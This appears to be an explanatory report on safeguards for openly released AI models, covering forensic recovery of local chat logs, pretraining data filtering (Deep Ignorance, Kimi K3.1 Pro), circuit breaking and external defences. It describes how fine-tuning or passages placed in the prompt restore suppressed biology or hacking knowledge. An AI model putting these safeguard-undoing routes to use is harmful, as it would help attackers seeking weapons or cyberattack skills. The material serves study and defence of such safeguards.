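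| Program | Prompts recovered from disk | Replies recovered from disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All | All |
| Ollama, typed at the command line | All | None |
| Ollama, sent by another program | None in the history file | None |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the launch command | All | Not reported |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | None | Not reported |

LM Studio saves each conversation as a readable file, with timestamps and the name of the model. It may also keep text from attached documents, even after the user deletes the originals. llama.cpp keeps no such history. The shell history may contain a prompt if the user included it in the command that started the program, but the text of an interactive chat may exist only in memory, which is lost at shutdown.

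The model file is evidence too. Every GGUF file begins with the same four letters, so investigators can search a disk for one even if the owner has renamed or moved it. The metadata can help them judge whether the model could have produced a particular text, but having the file doesn't show what the owner used it for.

For these recovery rates, Murtuza assumed that investigators had legal authority and full access to the machine, and that the suspect was an ordinary user who made no effort to hide anything, such as by using full-disk encryption. Recovering ten prompts from a fresh installation is also much easier than examining a computer with years of use. The paper is unclear about which version of LM Studio it tested, since it lists version 0.3.24 next to installer files for 0.2.22. Later versions of any of the programs may store conversations differently.

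These records also put people with legitimate secrets at risk. A doctor who uses LM Studio to keep patient data away from a cloud company may leave a complete copy of each conversation on the laptop, where a thief could read it if the disk is not encrypted.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer who cannot monitor a model after release can try to make it less dangerous beforehand, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that users have less harmful knowledge to extract. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

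The filter had two stages because examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computation. The first stage searched for terms that a language model had collected from specialised biology papers. More than 90% of the documents passed this check. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. This took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The strictest version had no classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of those in the main training stage. It certainly removed some harmless biology along with the dangerous material.

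O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the model each possible answer separately, so that it could not compare them directly, and compared the probabilities it gave them.

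On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

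That is a strong result, though the attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. It took 34 GPU-hours, about half as many as GPT4All's final training run took on older GPUs. A determined group could continue for much longer. The experiment shows that filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but not how much harder.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage there, the filtered models could answer questions about it. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage can also read it without a model. But a model that explains or combines difficult passages could still help a reader who doesn't fully understand them.

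The models were small, and trained too lightly to compete with leading models of their size. A multiple-choice test of related knowledge also does not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the training data as well, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In many cases the false documents raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

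### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot has used the same idea on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. Government agencies had tested the previous version, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

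| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, because the removal took away only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

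There are at least two likely reasons this worked less well than the biology filter. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so leaving material out of the new training could not erase what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill. A model can be good at chemistry or history without a particular fact about a virus, but one that can repair complicated code can often find ways to break it too. Removing much more of that ability would probably make the model worse at the programming work its customers want, including finding flaws in their own software.

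One developer's restraint also has little effect if a rival doesn't follow. DeepSeek's open model scored higher on Moonshot's test than the released K3.1 Pro did, so an attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead. Filtering doesn't affect unfiltered models that people already have, either.

Neither result is much evidence of how well a laptop model can hack. K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), so like K3 it needs a large server. The biology models were small enough to run on a laptop, and their developers had the resources to retrain them from scratch.

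Filtering is most promising for misuse that requires rare, specialised knowledge. It is much less useful against fraud, because writing a dishonest letter takes the same skills as writing a friendly one. A developer could not remove a model's ability to impersonate someone's son, for example, and still have a good chat model.

### Training that is meant to resist tampering

A developer can also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after the main training, in a way that later training will not easily undo. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one of the best methods of this kind, circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses two sets of text, one harmless and one harmful, and adds small LoRA tables at several layers of the model. Let $h_0(x)$ be the internal numbers that the original model produces for a text x at one of those layers, and $h(x)$ the numbers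 after the change. Training then tries to minimise

$$a\,\lVert h(x_{\text{safe}})-h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert + b\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x_{\text{harm}}),\,h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\bigr)$$

where a and b set the balance between the two goals. The first term keeps the model's processing of harmless text as it was. The second pushes its processing of harmful text away from the original until the two have nothing in common, at which point the cosine is zero. The model should then be unable to make sense of a dangerous request, however the user words it.

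Another method, latent adversarial training, teaches a model to resist attacks by repeatedly altering its internal numbers during training in whatever way is most likely to produce the unwanted answer. A related method called TAR simulates an attacker's retraining. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's general abilities.

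Circuit breaking worked well as long as nobody changed the weights. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and, unlike filtering, stopped the model from using a dangerous passage in the prompt. But it soon failed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove the safeguard. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions did not change after the same Wikipedia training.

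The likely explanation is that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can restore the original abilities. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the missing material from scratch.

Filtering and circuit breaking work better together, since filtering makes retraining harder and circuit breaking limits what the model does with supplied text. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted retraining together with a prompt containing the relevant passage, and someone with the weights can do both.

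### Defences outside the model

Other defences work whether or not the attacker's model has any safeguards, because they protect the target or control something else the attacker needs.

| Misuse | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Faster security updates | Unknown flaws and neglected machines |
| Ransomware | Offline backups and monitoring of file access | Backups do not prevent data theft |
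| Phishing and fraud | Sender checks, payment checks and removal of fake accounts | Some victims ignore the warnings |
| Biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Some suppliers may not screen |
| Use of other people's AI servers | Passwords and firewalls | Owners may not know their server is exposed |

Security updates have become more urgent because a published fix also reveals the flaw it repairs, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Software companies need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, and they can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers do. These measures help people whose software updates automatically, but not owners of old devices that no longer get updates.

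Security programs often detect ransomware by looking for known code. A model can write different code for each attack, so *Ransomware 3.0* recommends watching for suspicious access to sensitive files instead. A program that suddenly starts encrypting thousands of documents is suspicious whether a person or a model wrote it.

The exposed servers are easier to deal with. Clark advises owners to keep Ollama off the public internet and put a password check in front of any server that others need to reach. These steps would stop strangers from using the owner's model but would have no effect on someone who runs a model at home. Depending on the method, SentinelOne could not identify the type of network for 16 to 19% of the servers, so warning every owner would be difficult.

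The best opportunity to stop someone from making a biological weapon comes when they move from text to physical materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. They can do this whether the customer got the idea from a hosted chatbot, a local model or a textbook. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another.
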